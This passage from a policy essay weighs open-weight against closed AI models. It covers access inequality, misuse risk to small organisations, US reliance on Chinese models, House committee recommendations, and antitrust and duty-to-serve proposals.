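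Defenders of proprietary models can reply that a free chatbot helps a poor student more than the downloadable weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI tools in less than three years, a faster spread than that of the internet or the smartphone. Few of those people own a machine that can run a strong model, so most of them must have used a service hosted by someone else. The main closed developers all offer a free version that requires no server or technical skill.

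This reply is strong on basic access but weaker on the other inequalities, because the company decides how good the free version is, which countries get it and how long it lasts. Startups also can't build products on a free chatbot, even if students can learn from it.

The other reply is that if criminals use open-weight models for fraud and hacking, the damage may fall hardest on people and organisations with the fewest defences. A large bank has a security team and can get the best closed models through a vetted programme, while a village clinic may have one part-time technician and software that nobody has updated for years.

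The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Small lenders elsewhere are unlikely to withstand attacks that breached large banks in a rich country.

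Small organisations may not suffer more in total, because attackers often prefer victims with money. Nobody seems to have counted the victims of AI-assisted attacks by wealth or size, so the claim that small organisations suffer more is plausible but untested. Withholding the next model would not protect a clinic from the models that criminals already have, although it might prevent worse attacks.

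The justice argument therefore has to cover victims as well as users. A village clinic might benefit from a cheap open model that translates patients' notes, but lose its records to an attacker using the same model. With a small, specialised model, the benefit is likely to outweigh the harm, since such a model is little use to an attacker. If a frontier model can break into well-defended systems, the clinic would have good reason to want its open release delayed.

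### Dependence on Chinese developers

Customers who leave the American closed developers mostly switch to Chinese models. Chinese models averaged 11 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025, according to The Decoder. Their share exceeded 30 percent in every week after 8 February 2026 and was near 60 percent by July, according to Rogin and Frankel.

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this shift. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its main coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

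The companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, Uren reports, and Airbnb said that proprietary models offered only "limited flexibility". The chairs had acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee, that companies may want an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers". Concentration among American closed developers is therefore one cause of the dependence that worries the chairs.

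The chairs' main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

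The chairs also think the low prices are temporary. They write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. Licence terms for large commercial users are already tightening, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy that combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

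The Huawei comparison shows that small buyers are the most likely to choose the cheap product and the least able to replace it. But it is misleading about who pays for the replacement. American carriers had Congress to pay for new equipment, while a health ministry in a poor country that had to give up a Chinese model would probably have to find the money itself.

But a model on a company's own server doesn't depend on its maker the way network equipment does. How hard the model is to replace depends on how the company uses it. A firm that sends ordinary requests to Kimi can quickly switch to another model. Anysphere trained its own model on top of Kimi K2.5 and would have to repeat that work on a different base, which could take months.

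Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere, which develops Cursor, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which develops Grok, bought Anysphere in August, so Anysphere, unlike most small firms, now has an owner that can supply a replacement.

Uren finds the chairs' evidence on security "a bit handwavy". The chairs warn of dangers that ordinary tests may not detect, but any AI system could have such dangers. DoorDash treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks the model files before using them. These precautions make sense for an American model too, though a firm without security staff is less likely to take them.

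CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology along with security flaws, even if nobody in Beijing acts to bring this about. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* replies that people who call for restrictions cite little or no evidence of a threat to national security. It compares such restrictions to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and fewer choices while Chinese cars took over other markets.

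Countries outside the United States and China have to choose between two foreign suppliers, and they could lose access to both. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both governments had signalled limits on open-weight models. A country that had built its public services on Chinese models would keep the versions it had downloaded, but it could be stuck with them while richer countries moved to newer models.

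The chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These rules would extend an October order that excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. A large defence contractor could absorb the cost of switching to an American closed model, while a ten-person subcontractor might struggle to. If the ban came before a cheap American alternative existed, it would widen the gap between large and small firms.

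### Public computing, antitrust and duties to serve

To address that problem, the chairs propose a "national American open-weight initiative". According to Mint, it would combine public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. That access would amount to permitted distillation, since American open-weight developers could train their models on the outputs of Claude or GPT. Some of the closed developers' spending would then help their competitors, and the closed developers would presumably want payment or protection in return.

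Competing has support in both parties. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House's China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that America had to lead on open source "for the world". A publicly supported model would help a university in Nairobi only if the government published the weights and kept them free of export controls.

Public computing addresses the shortage of computing power, which open weights leave in place. It could let researchers train models as well as study them, and a public cloud could offer small firms an alternative to the three largest cloud providers. The difficulty is scale, since even K2 Horizon, a public project, is far weaker than the leading open-weight models. Governments may get more for their money by funding shared tools. Smith and colleagues report that France paid for the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library downloaded more than 3.5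 billion times.

Antitrust law addresses concentration more directly, but *An Antimonopoly Approach* expects it to fall short. Courts deal with one case at a time, after the harm has begun, and a case can take years. By the time a judge ruled on the market for one generation of models, customers would be using a newer one. American courts have also narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past four decades. Merger review can act sooner, before a deal closes, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an obvious candidate.

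Antitrust law can also hinder safety. An agreement between developers to slow down could break the law, as could cooperation against distillation. A regulator would have to allow cooperation on safety without letting companies fix prices or shut out rivals.

*An Antimonopoly Approach* prefers rules that apply in advance, like those that have long governed railways and telephone companies. Such rules could do several things:

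- make a provider serve any paying customer on the same published terms
- require systems to work together, so that customers can switch
- stop a cloud company from also owning businesses that compete with its customers
- limit prices

A duty to treat customers equally would have prohibited the Anthropic policy on suspected competitors that Konwinski objected to. Rules on switching would help customers when a developer changes its service. When OpenAI changed its access points for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings.

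In one respect, these duties would help small firms more than publishing weights would, because they would cover the best models and not just those a few months behind. But a simple duty to serve everyone would undo much of the safety case for closed models. Anthropic could hardly vet customers for Mythos 5 if it had to sell to all of them, and it might have had to supply the Pentagon with the surveillance tools it refused to provide.

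Lawmakers could get around this by letting a developer refuse a customer for reasons it had published beforehand, such as a failed identity check, and by giving the customer a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Developers could then legally refuse to help a stranger modify a virus, but not refuse a customer for being a competitor. The harder cases fall in between, such as a biologist at a little-known university whose credentials an American company can't easily check. Unless someone pays for that check, the developer will find it cheaper to refuse, and researchers in poorer countries will be refused most often.

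A duty to serve is also limited by the reach of the government that imposes it. Congress could require Anthropic to treat a small firm in Ohio like a large one in New York. It is much less likely to give a firm in Lagos the same right, particularly when the US government wants to keep the power to cut off foreign customers. Nigeria could impose its own duty on companies that do business there, but a developer that disliked the terms could leave the country.
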